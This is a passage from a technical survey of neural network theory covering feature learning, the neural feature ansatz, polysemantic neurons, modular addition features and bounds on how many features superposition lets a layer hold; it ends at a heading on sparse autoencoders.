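In the kernel limit, training does not change the inner product of the hidden activations for any two inputs (divided by the width). Yang and Hu conclude that pretraining is useless in this limit, because a new readout fitted to the pretrained features does no better than one fitted to random features. A linear probe with a penalty on squared weights also does no better on the pretrained features, since its predictions depend on the activations only through these inner products. PyTorch's default scaling also has a kernel limit when the learning rate is low enough for stable training, although finite networks with that scaling do learn features.

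The mean-field limit works differently. Write a network with one hidden layer as

$$f(x) = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

With squared error, very small steps and a learning rate proportional to $d$, the incoming weights of neuron $i$ move at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The other neurons affect this rate only through the output $f(x)$. As the width grows, $f(x)$ becomes an average over a distribution of pairs $(a, w)$. A neuron's own $(a, w)$ and the current distribution then determine how it moves, and training changes the distribution as the neurons move. Two neurons that start with the same $(a, w)$ stay identical, and widening the layer only draws more samples from the same distribution. A mean-field result can therefore predict what share of neurons will respond to a feature, but not which ones.

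### One gradient step

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with $D$ coordinates, and the target $y = g(u\cdot x)$ depends on a single unit direction $u$. The output starts near zero, so the first step with learning rate $\eta$ adds to neuron $i$

$$\eta\,a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(u\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The input $x$ is the sum of its projection onto the plane of $u$ and $w_i$ and a remainder. The remainder has mean zero and is independent of both $u\cdot x$ and $w_i\cdot x$, so it averages out. The step therefore stays in the plane, and $u$ is the only new direction the neuron can gain. If the target depends on several directions, the neuron can gain only combinations of those.

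For the target $y = u\cdot x$ and ReLU neurons, the step is exactly $\eta a_i u/2$. When $D = 100$, a cosine of 0.1 with $u$ is typical of a random direction. If $w_i$ starts with that cosine and length 1, a step with $\eta a_i = 2$ raises the cosine to 0.74. In the kernel regime the step is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so with $d = 10{,}000$ neurons the cosine rises only to 0.11.

Targets with no linear part, such as $g(t) = t^3 - 3t$, are much harder. In high dimensions $w_i$ is nearly perpendicular to $u$, so whether the neuron is active is almost independent of $u\cdot x$. Since $g(t)$ is also uncorrelated with $t$, the average step along $u$ is close to zero.

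### Two steps at proportional width

This calculation assumes unlimited data. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) let the width $d$, the input dimension $D$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion, so sampling noise never disappears. They keep the random readout fixed and train the first layer for two steps to increase the correlation between outputs and labels. The learning rates of these steps scale as $d^{\alpha_1}$ and $d^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents at least 0 and below $1/2$. They assume Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation and target functions.

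The first step, which earlier work had already analysed, adds the same direction to every neuron in different amounts:

$$\hat\beta = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

Part of $\hat\beta$ is noise. For $y = u\cdot x$ and as many examples as input dimensions, its cosine with $u$ is about 0.71.

The second step can add up to $\lfloor \alpha_2/(1/2-\alpha_1)\rfloor$ further directions (or fewer, if the activation function has a low degree). The $k$-th of them is

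$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\hat y_i^{\,k}\,x_i, \qquad \hat y_i = \hat\beta\cdot x_i.$$

If $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 < 1/2$ there are none, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one larger step.

Moniri and Hassani prove that if the second step uses fresh examples, the weights never align with a direction in which the target has no linear part. If it reuses the first step's examples, they can align with it, because the first step has already begun to memorise the labels. In that case $\hat y_i$ contains a contribution from example $i$ itself, $y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2/n \approx (D/n)\,y_i$, so the product $y_i\hat y_i^2$ contains $y_i^3$, and the cube of $t^3-3t$ is correlated with $t$. In this example the inner product of the new direction with $u$ approaches $324(D/n)^2$, so the effect shrinks with more data.

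They simulated this target with 40,000 examples, 14,000 input dimensions and 20,000 neurons. The second-strongest direction of the first-layer weights aligned with $u$ when training reused data, but no direction did when the data was fresh.

### One step in a deep linear network

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what one step does at every depth. They use a mean-field scaling and take the width to infinity for a fixed dataset. Let $K$ contain the inner products of the inputs (divided by $D$) and $y$ the labels. In layer $\ell$, the inner products of the activations change from $K$ to

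$$K + \frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\,K y y^\top K.$$

The added term makes two inputs more similar if a linear model trained for one step would give them predictions of the same sign. The depth factor is 1 in the first layer and 14 in the third, so later layers change more.

These features align with the target, but they don't always predict it better than the original inputs do. Fitting a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) to the new activations gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which only reverses some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, no step size or penalty makes the new features beat a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. The new features do have an advantage when the inputs vary much more along one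 direction and that direction predicts the target well enough relative to the noise.

### The neural feature ansatz

Results about one or two steps do not describe a fully trained network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a formula for trained weights. Define the average gradient outer product

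$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

For any unit direction $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the average squared slope of the output along $v$. Under the neural feature ansatz, $W_1^\top W_1$ is proportional to $G$, so the first layer most strongly amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive. The ansatz extends to later layers, with the gradient taken with respect to each layer's input.

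Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for some special training schemes that update one layer at a time. They also trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular tasks, with first-layer weights initialised near zero, and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. In a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs, both matrices put the most weight on the eyes. Replacing the lips on every test face with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

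**Linear networks.** Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version with an exponent. In a linear network with two layers, let $E$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = -W_2^\top E, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = -E\,W_1^\top.$$

Both $W_2^\top W_2$ and $W_1W_1^\top$ then change at the same rate, $-(W_2^\top E W_1^\top + W_1E^\top W_2)$, so their difference stays constant. If the initial weights are balanced, meaning that this difference is zero, then

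$$G = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1W_1^\top) W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2.$$

Repeating the substitution for $L$ layers gives $W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$ at every moment of training. Adding layers therefore shrinks the differences in importance between directions. If $G$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1, then $W_1^\top W_1$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1 in a two-layer network, but about 2.5 and 1 in a five-layer one. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so an analyst can still see from $W_1^\top W_1$ which directions matter, but needs to correct for depth to find how much each one matters.

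This alignment requires the layers to be balanced. The network from the previous section with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $W_2 = W_1^{-1}$ computes the identity, so $G$ is the identity matrix, and no power of it is proportional to $W_1^\top W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(100, 0.01)$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance between layers as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The bound on the remaining gap between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G^{1/L}$ shrinks more slowly, as $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, and deeper networks did align more slowly in experiments.

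**Nonlinear networks.** Tansley and colleagues also give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where all four sign combinations are equally likely. Each neuron is active half the time, and both are active a quarter of the time, so

$$W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every positive power of $G$ has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so the ansatz fails for every exponent. Rescaling the neurons does not help, because $W_1^\top W_1$ stays diagonal. A third neuron with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and a readout weight of zero would make the ansatz hold exactly, but weight decay would shrink its incoming weights to zero.

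The usual evidence would not reveal this failure. Each entry of $G$ is $\frac14$ plus $\frac14$ times the corresponding entry of $W_1^\top W_1$, so the Pearson correlation between the two matrices, the measure Radhakrishnan and colleagues report, is exactly 1. Their high correlations are good evidence that trained weights identify the inputs to which the network is sensitive, but weaker evidence that the two matrices are proportional.

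The ansatz also does not guarantee that the weights describe the task, because small ripples in a function can dominate its gradient while barely changing its output. But when Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a target that depended on 5 directions out of 20, the first-layer weights captured this low-dimensional structure, and did so more accurately with more data.

### Neurons that mix features by accident

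The matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ sums over all the neurons, so it doesn't determine what any single neuron responds to. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance in a layer with more than enough neurons for its features.

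An earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the model. A network with $M$ features and $d \ge M$ neurons learns to reproduce its input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^\top x)$. Only one feature is active at a time, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations with strength $\lambda$. Let $w_i$ be the vector of feature $i$'s weights to all the neurons. If interference is ignored, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

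$$(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda,$$

up to constants. Large weights grow and small ones shrink, until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest weight at the start.

Two features choose the same neuron with probability $1/d$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the one with the smaller weight has to give way. If the signs are opposite, both can stay. Suppose the neuron's activation is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for aeroplanes. When the input is a dog, the output for "aeroplane" is negative before the final ReLU, which turns it into the correct value of zero. There are about $M^2/2$ pairs and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

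$$\frac{M^2}{4d}.$$

With 256 features, this gives 64 neurons at a width of 256 and still 4 at a width of 4,096. Simulations over this range agreed with the formula. The proofs cover only how the weights become sparse without interference, and the argument about collisions is informal.

The result relies heavily on features never occurring together. If an image contained both a dog and an aeroplane, their activations would cancel and the network would reproduce neither, so separating them would lower the loss. The result also depends on the penalty, because without it one can rotate the hidden layer without changing the loss, and no single neuron has a special role. Shi and colleagues note that noise can have the same effect as the penalty. They also warn that one cannot tell from a neuron's mixed responses whether superposition or an accident of initialisation caused them.

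### Neurons that specialise

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) find the opposite tendency in clustered data where the target depends on a different input direction in each cluster. A neuron specialises if its weights lie close to the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and that cluster's predictive direction.

They prove that every neuron specialises early in training, under these conditions:

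- $K$ equally likely Gaussian clusters in $2K$ dimensions, with unit variance in every direction;
- means and predictive directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another;
- the same cubic function, proportional to $t^3 - 3t$, in every cluster;
- a ReLU network with one hidden layer that trains on the full distribution in very small steps;
- readout weights of zero and sufficiently small random hidden weights at the start.

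While the output is close to zero, the neurons barely affect one another, and each turns in the direction that increases the size of its own correlation with the target, $\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]$. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so a neuron that starts in a random direction almost surely aligns with a single cluster. Each neuron's cluster is random and independent of the others, and about 200 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability.

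The theorem covers only a neuron's weights, so a specialised neuron may still fire on other clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues measured how specialised neurons respond to other clusters in trained networks with 4,096 neurons. They counted a neuron as specialised if its weights had a cosine of at least 0.9 with one cluster's plane. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated activations, which pass one linear function of the input through a nonlinearity and multiply the result by a second linear function.

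| Activation | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, fire mainly on own cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, fire mainly on own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 22% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 40% | 69% |

The first and third columns give shares of the neurons that contribute appreciably to the output. Randomly oriented weights gave essentially no specialised neurons, so training produces them. But most ReLU neurons did not specialise, even on data designed to make them do so, whereas under the theorem every neuron does. The experiments also ran ordinary training to completion, while the theorem applies to the early phase.

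Clustered data also expose a limit of the neural feature ansatz. If each of $K$ equally common clusters has its own predictive direction, $G$ weights these directions equally and does not show which one matters in which cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a kernel method given the exact $G$ needs more samples than any fixed power of $K$ to learn such a target. For the best-fitting network with limited weights, a number of samples polynomial in $K$ is enough, although the proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network.

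The two theories reach different conclusions about mixing because the competition in each is different. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, neurons compete for each feature, and one neuron can win two features. In the clustered model, clusters compete within each neuron, so each neuron ends up with one cluster.

### Predicting the features for modular addition

Modular addition is the task of computing $c = (a+b) \bmod p$, like adding hours on a clock with $p$ hours. Researchers inspected trained networks and found that the networks represent numbers as waves, $\cos(2\pi ka/p + \phi)$ with a whole-number frequency $k$. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) then derived these features from the task.

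Their network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares the sum of one weight for $a$ and one for $b$. They prove that if the width is at least $4(p-1)$, then in every network with the largest possible margin on all $p^2$ inputs, each neuron has exactly one frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. The margin is relative to a particular norm of the weights.

A single frequency $k$ would be enough to compute $a+b \bmod p$, since $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ is largest when $c$ is the right answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar fact for wide ReLU networks with random phases and any choice of nonzero frequencies. But using all the frequencies gives a much larger margin. With $p = 23$ and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up 0.96. Averaged over all 11 frequencies, the right answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores $-0.05$.

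The theorem describes the best solution when regularisation is vanishingly weak, but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, training approached the predicted margin and produced weights of the predicted form.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, inspected all 512 neurons of a ReLU network trained with $p = 23$. Each had one frequency, and together they covered all 11. Their network uses the same weights for $a$ and $b$, and each neuron's output wave had twice the phase of its input wave. This is what the algorithm needs. For squared neurons with evenly spread phases, the average contribution at frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ is

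$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c).$$

When $a \ne b$, the scores summed over the 11 frequencies are 5.25 for the right answer, about 2.4 for the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$, and $-0.5$ for all others. He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function. The network always answers correctly, but it consistently scores $2a$ and $2b$ above the other wrong answers, which one would not guess from the task.

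They also prove, mainly for squared neurons with small initial weights, that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the frequency with the best combination of large initial size and well-aligned initial phases, so one can predict a neuron's feature from its starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts the order in which a network learns frequencies. When the numbers were encoded with three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the strongest first. For a generalised form of modular addition, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron learns one frequency and that the neurons are spread evenly over all the frequencies.

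These predictions are unusually precise because the theorist knows every possible input and the task has an exact symmetry. Training on only part of the addition table complicates them. He et al. found that the network then first memorises its examples using a distorted version of the waves, and weight decay later removes the distortion. The features an analyst finds therefore depend on when training stops.

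## How many features can a layer hold and still let a decoder read them?

Language models probably represent far more features than a layer has neurons, so many of them have to share dimensions. How many can share depends on the decoder and on how often it is allowed to fail. With a million features and at most 50 active at once, the known bounds range from about 500 to about 34,500 dimensions, leaving out constant factors that matter a lot.

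### Two features in one dimension

The standard model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage and colleagues (2022). A small network compresses $M$ feature values into $d < M$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Az, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top h + b).$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error. The network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. A negative bias lowers every reading a little, so the ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

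Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the layer stores them in opposite directions, $h = z_1 - z_2$. The decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It makes a mistake only when both are active, because then $h = 0$ and it reports neither. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$, and the variance of each is $p(1-p)$, so

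$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.01$, a single ReLU neuron can explain 99% of a feature's variance. A linear decoder, such as a linear probe, can explain at most half, however rare the features are, because each feature always contributes half the variance of $h$.

The alternative is to store only $z_1$ and always guess $p$ for $z_2$. That gives a total error of $p(1-p)$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, so sharing is better when $p < 1/3$.

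In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use colours to show why sparsity matters. They store red, green and blue in a plane, along three directions 120° apart. The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours leaves the activations unchanged. A dark red of $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a salmon pink of $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ have identical activations, so no decoder can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever active.

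### How much must the directions overlap?

If $M$ directions have unit length, their inner products form a matrix $A^\top A$ with ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to $M$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least $M^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal leaves a lower bound on the total overlap:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2 \ge \frac{M(M-d)}{d}.$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives the Welch bound on the largest overlap:

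$$\max_{i\neq j}|\langle a_i,a_j\rangle| \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d(M-1)}}.$$

When $M$ is much larger than $d$, this lower bound is close to $1/\sqrt d$. A million directions in 10,000 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least about 0.01.

These bounds are geometric, and turning them into reading errors requires further assumptions. Suppose the features have mean zero, equal variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation. If a linear decoder reads each feature along its own direction, its total squared error is exactly $\sigma^2$ times the total overlap. A decoder that uses other reading vectors $b_i$ can do better, but the matrix $B^\top A$ has rank at most $d$, so its total error is still at least $\sigma^2(M-d)$. A linear decoder therefore explains at most $d/M$ of each feature's variance on average. This limit is 1/2 in the two-feature example and 1% for a million features in 10,000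 dimensions, and making the features sparser does not raise it.

A low $R^2$ for a rare feature is poor evidence that a linear probe can't detect it. A feature that is active on 50 inputs in a million has a variance of only 0.00005. With 50 active features and random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference is $\sqrt{50/10{,}000} \approx 0.07$. Its square is 0.005, a hundred times the feature's variance, so $R^2$ is very low. But a threshold of 0.5 would almost always distinguish an active feature from an inactive one.

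### One linear map for every combination

Garg and colleagues use a criterion that suits this situation better. They ask for directions $a_i$ and reading vectors $b_i$ such that one linear map reads every feature to within $\varepsilon$, whenever at most $k$ features are nonzero and their values lie between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order $k^2\log M/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, using nearly orthogonal directions:

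1. Give each direction random entries of $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The inner product of two directions is then an average of $d$ random signs, and its size exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$.
2. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs. If $d > 4\ln M/\mu^2$, the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below 1, so some choice of directions keeps every overlap below $\mu$.
3. Set $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ and read each feature along its own direction. At most $k$ active features interfere, each by less than $\varepsilon/k$, so the total error is less than $\varepsilon$.

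They also prove that, for fixed $\varepsilon$, the width must be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(M/k)$. This is harder, because the reading vectors may differ from the directions. The proof looks for one feature with many others interfering in the same direction:

1. The matrix $B^\top A$ has diagonal entries near 1 and rank at most $d$. A theorem of Alon shows that such a matrix needs a high rank if all its off-diagonal entries are small. If $d$ is too small, any group of $M/(4k+1)$ features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.
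2. Draw a graph with a node for each feature and an edge between each interfering pair. Every group of that size contains an edge, and Turán's theorem says that a graph with this property must have many edges. There are enough of them that at least $2k$ features interfere with the reading of some single feature.
3. At least $k$ of those $2k$ interfere with the same sign. Activating exactly these gives an error above $\varepsilon$.

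With a million features and $k = 50$, every group of about 5,000 features contains a pair that interfere with each other. At least one feature receives interference from 100 others, and 50 of those shift its reading in the same direction.

For these numbers, $k^2\ln M$ is about 34,500. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this, but its proof gives $4/\varepsilon^2$. Telling active from inactive on/off features with a threshold of 0.5 requires $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for which the proof gives a sufficient width of about 553,000 dimensions. That is more than half of the million dimensions needed to give every feature its own. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the result is 13.8 million, which is useless because a million would be enough. The figure of 34,500 shows how the requirement scales, but this proof doesn't show that 34,500 dimensions are enough.

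The lower bound also has a gap at these numbers. As stated, it requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt M$, which is 0.79 here and too coarse to be of interest. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they expect $k$ to be of order $\log M$, about 14 here. They also prove a version for on/off features, which requires only that some threshold separate active from inactive readings of each feature. This version gives a lower bound of the same order, and its proof works for $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 50$, although Alon's theorem leaves the constant unspecified.

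If a ReLU neuron can separate a feature's active and inactive states, so can a threshold on the neuron's linear map alone. The threshold version therefore implies that adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change the order of the worst-case width, even though a ReLU greatly reduced the average error in the two-feature example.

### Similar directions can still be readable

The proof of the lower bound has to allow for unusual arrangements of storage and reading directions. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal directions $c_1, \dots, c_M$ and two more, $u$ and $v$. One can store feature $i$ along $c_i + 3u$ and read it along $c_i + 3v$. Any two storage directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's reading vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own storage direction. The decoder still works because the inner product of $c_i + 3v$ with $c_j + 3u$ is close to that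 of $c_i$ with $c_j$. This construction needs a larger constant in the width.

Whether a decoder confuses two features depends on the overlap between one feature's reading vector and the other's storage direction, so a high cosine between their storage directions does not prove that it confuses them. But if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's reading vector must nearly match its own storage direction, and different features' storage directions must be nearly orthogonal.

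### Decoders that use sparsity

A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active. One such decoder comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Among all the lists of feature values that fit the activations, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the colour example, it picks the dark red, with a sum of 1/3, over the salmon pink, with a sum of 7/3.

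By a classical theorem, a width of order $k\log(M/k)$ is enough for this method to recover every $k$-sparse input exactly, provided the directions are suitable. For a million features and $k = 50$, that width is about 495, again before constants. Random directions are usually suitable. Spreading the directions as far apart as possible isn't enough. The three colours are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and recovery still fails when all three are active.

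This scaling cannot be improved much when activations have limited precision. There are about $3\times10^{235}$ ways to choose 50 features out of a million, so identifying which 50 are active takes about 782 bits. At 8 bits per dimension, a decoder needs at least 98 dimensions.

A network's next layer can't carry out this optimisation in one step. Features packed this tightly could therefore be present in a layer even though neither a linear probe nor a neuron in the next layer can reliably read them. The network might still be able to use them, since Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this kind. All of these decoders also require the feature directions as input. Finding those directions from activations alone is a separate problem, covered in the next section.

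### Reading most combinations

The $k^2$ in the linear bound comes from inputs on which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, each overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so $k$ of them can add up to $k/\sqrt d$ in the worst case. Usually the overlaps partly cancel, and the sum is closer to $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping this typical sum small takes a width $d$ proportional to $k$.

Vompa turns this into a guarantee. Fix a set of at most $k$ active features, then draw all the directions at random. Without noise, reading each feature along its own direction is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for all $M$ features, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

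$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

The table compares the three results for a million features and $k = 50$. The last column uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and, for the second row, a 1% chance of failure.

| What the decoder must do | Decoder | Order of width | Without constants | With the proof's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every $k$-sparse input | Linear | $k^2\log M$ | 34,500 | 553,000 |
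| Read one set of $k$ features, fixed in advance | Linear | $k\log M$ | 690 | 7,600 |
| Recover every $k$-sparse input exactly | Sparse optimisation | $k\log(M/k)$ | 495 | – |

The two linear results are compatible because Vompa's guarantee covers one active set at a time. With a failure rate of 1%, the decoder would still misread around $10^{233}$ sets.

One result can also be derived from the other. To cover every set of 50 on/off features at once, the failure probability for each set must be smaller by a factor of $3\times10^{235}$. This adds 542 to a logarithm that was 19 and raises the required width from 7,600 to about 225,000. The added 542 is roughly $k\ln(M/k)$, so the width again grows as $k^2$.

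A researcher studying a trained network has one fixed set of directions and many inputs, which matches neither setting exactly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues come closer by fixing the directions and drawing the inputs at random, with each feature on or off independently. If the directions are evenly spread and have small overlaps, a ReLU decoder with a suitable bias very probably identifies exactly the active features, as long as their expected number is at most of order $d/\log M$. For the decoder to succeed on every input, the number of active features has to be much smaller, of order $\sqrt d$ for the best-spread directions and $\sqrt{d/\log M}$ for random ones.

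Averaging over inputs therefore gives the same scaling as averaging over directions. But features in real text are not independent, and if features that occur together also produce interference of the same sign, errors will be more common than the theorem suggests. The average-case guarantee also doesn't apply when someone who knows the directions searches for a combination that the decoder misreads.

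Even among average-case results, the constant factor in the required width depends on how success is defined. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a decoder that must compute the AND of every pair of features. Making the expected number of errors vanish can take twice the width needed to get every output right with high probability, because a few unlucky draws produce many errors at once.

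### When is it worth sharing dimensions?

That a decoder could read overlapping features doesn't mean that a network gains by storing them that way. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, find the exact condition in a model with squared activations. The features $z_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the target is $\sum_i v_i z_i^2$, where $v_i > 0$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has $d < M$ neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it outputs their total plus a constant. If $a_i$ holds feature $i$'s weights to the neurons and $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[z_i^4]$, the best constant gives an expected squared error of

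$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\left(\lVert a_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2.$$

The first sum penalises features whose weights are too small or too large. The second sum comes from products $z_iz_j$, which appear in the output but not in the target.

Two features of importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to find the condition. If the neuron serves only one feature, the error is $\kappa - 1$. If it serves both equally, the best squared weight for each is $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ and the error is

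$$\frac{4(\kappa-1)}{\kappa+1},$$

which is smaller exactly when $\kappa > 3$. A normal distribution has $\kappa = 3$, and rare features have much more. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and then uniformly distributed around zero, $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, so sharing is better when $p < 0.6$.

For more features, Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2}.$$

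A feature's capacity is 1 if it has a dimension to itself and less if it shares, and the capacities add up to at most $d$. The best network gives each feature more capacity until the benefit of a further increase falls to the same level for every feature. When $\kappa > 3$, features with importance above some value $\lambda$ therefore get their own dimension, those below $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. At $p = 0.2$, for example, $\kappa = 9$ and features with importance between $\lambda/4$ and $\lambda$ share. When $\kappa \le 3$, the best network gives the $d$ most important features a dimension each and drops the rest.

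The threshold of 3 is specific to this model and its loss. In the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, sharing is better whenever features are independent and rare enough. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows this by starting with $d$ orthogonal features and placing one more opposite an existing feature. Representing the new feature removes an error of order $p$, while the two features interfere only when both are active, which adds an error of order $p^2$. Elhage and colleagues found such opposite pairs in trained networks, along with triangles and pentagons. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in a pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon.

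Even when features can share dimensions, a layer may still fail to represent some of them. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, the features still split into a group with clear directions and a group whose directions had almost vanished. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature.

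They estimate that this happens at a width of order $k\log(M/k)$, where $k = pM$ is now the average number of active features. Dropping a feature gives an error proportional to $p$ at any width. Keeping it gives an error proportional to $p^2M\log(1/p)/d$, because of interference. The two errors are comparable when $d$ is about $pM\log(1/p)$, which equals $k\log(M/k)$. The estimate treats interference as Gaussian noise and is not a theorem, but it matched the experiments. It has the same form as the width for sparse optimisation, even though the decoder here is a single ReLU step, because the network only has to keep the average error low.

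If some features are more common than others, the network represents the rarest ones last and needs more width to represent them all. A layer that is too narrow is therefore most likely to be missing the rare features, which matters to anyone looking for signs of rare but dangerous behaviour.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds on the average error for a similar network that replaces ReLU with an odd power, $t^q$. They measure how much the network reduces the loss compared with always outputting zero. With orthogonal directions the best reduction is of order $pd$, and a linear network does no better with any directions. With overlapping directions, a sufficiently large $d$ and $M > d^q$, the best reduction lies between

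$$\min(pd^q,\ dp^{1/q}) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(pd^q,\ d),$$

up to constants. (The limit of $d$ assumes that the values of active features have a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one.)

When $p$ is below $d^{-q}$, the two bounds agree, and superposition improves on orthogonal directions by a factor of order $d^{q-1}$. The upper bound $pd^q$ holds because the $q$-th power of an inner product in $d$ dimensions is an inner product in $d^q$ dimensions, so the network can do no better than a linear decoder with $d^q$ inputs.

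For less sparse features, the bounds leave a wide gap. One example is a layer with 90 dimensions and a million features, of which an average of 50 are active, each with unit variance when active. With cubes, and ignoring constants, the reduction lies between 3.3 and 36 out of a possible 50, while orthogonal directions would achieve 0.0045.

The proof of the lower bound uses $d^q$ directions whose overlaps are all within a constant factor of the Welch bound. Random directions overlap slightly too much for the proof, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use finite fields to construct directions that overlap less. They doubt that gradient descent finds such structured solutions, and they list what it finds instead as an open problem.

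## Can sparse autoencoders recover the true features?

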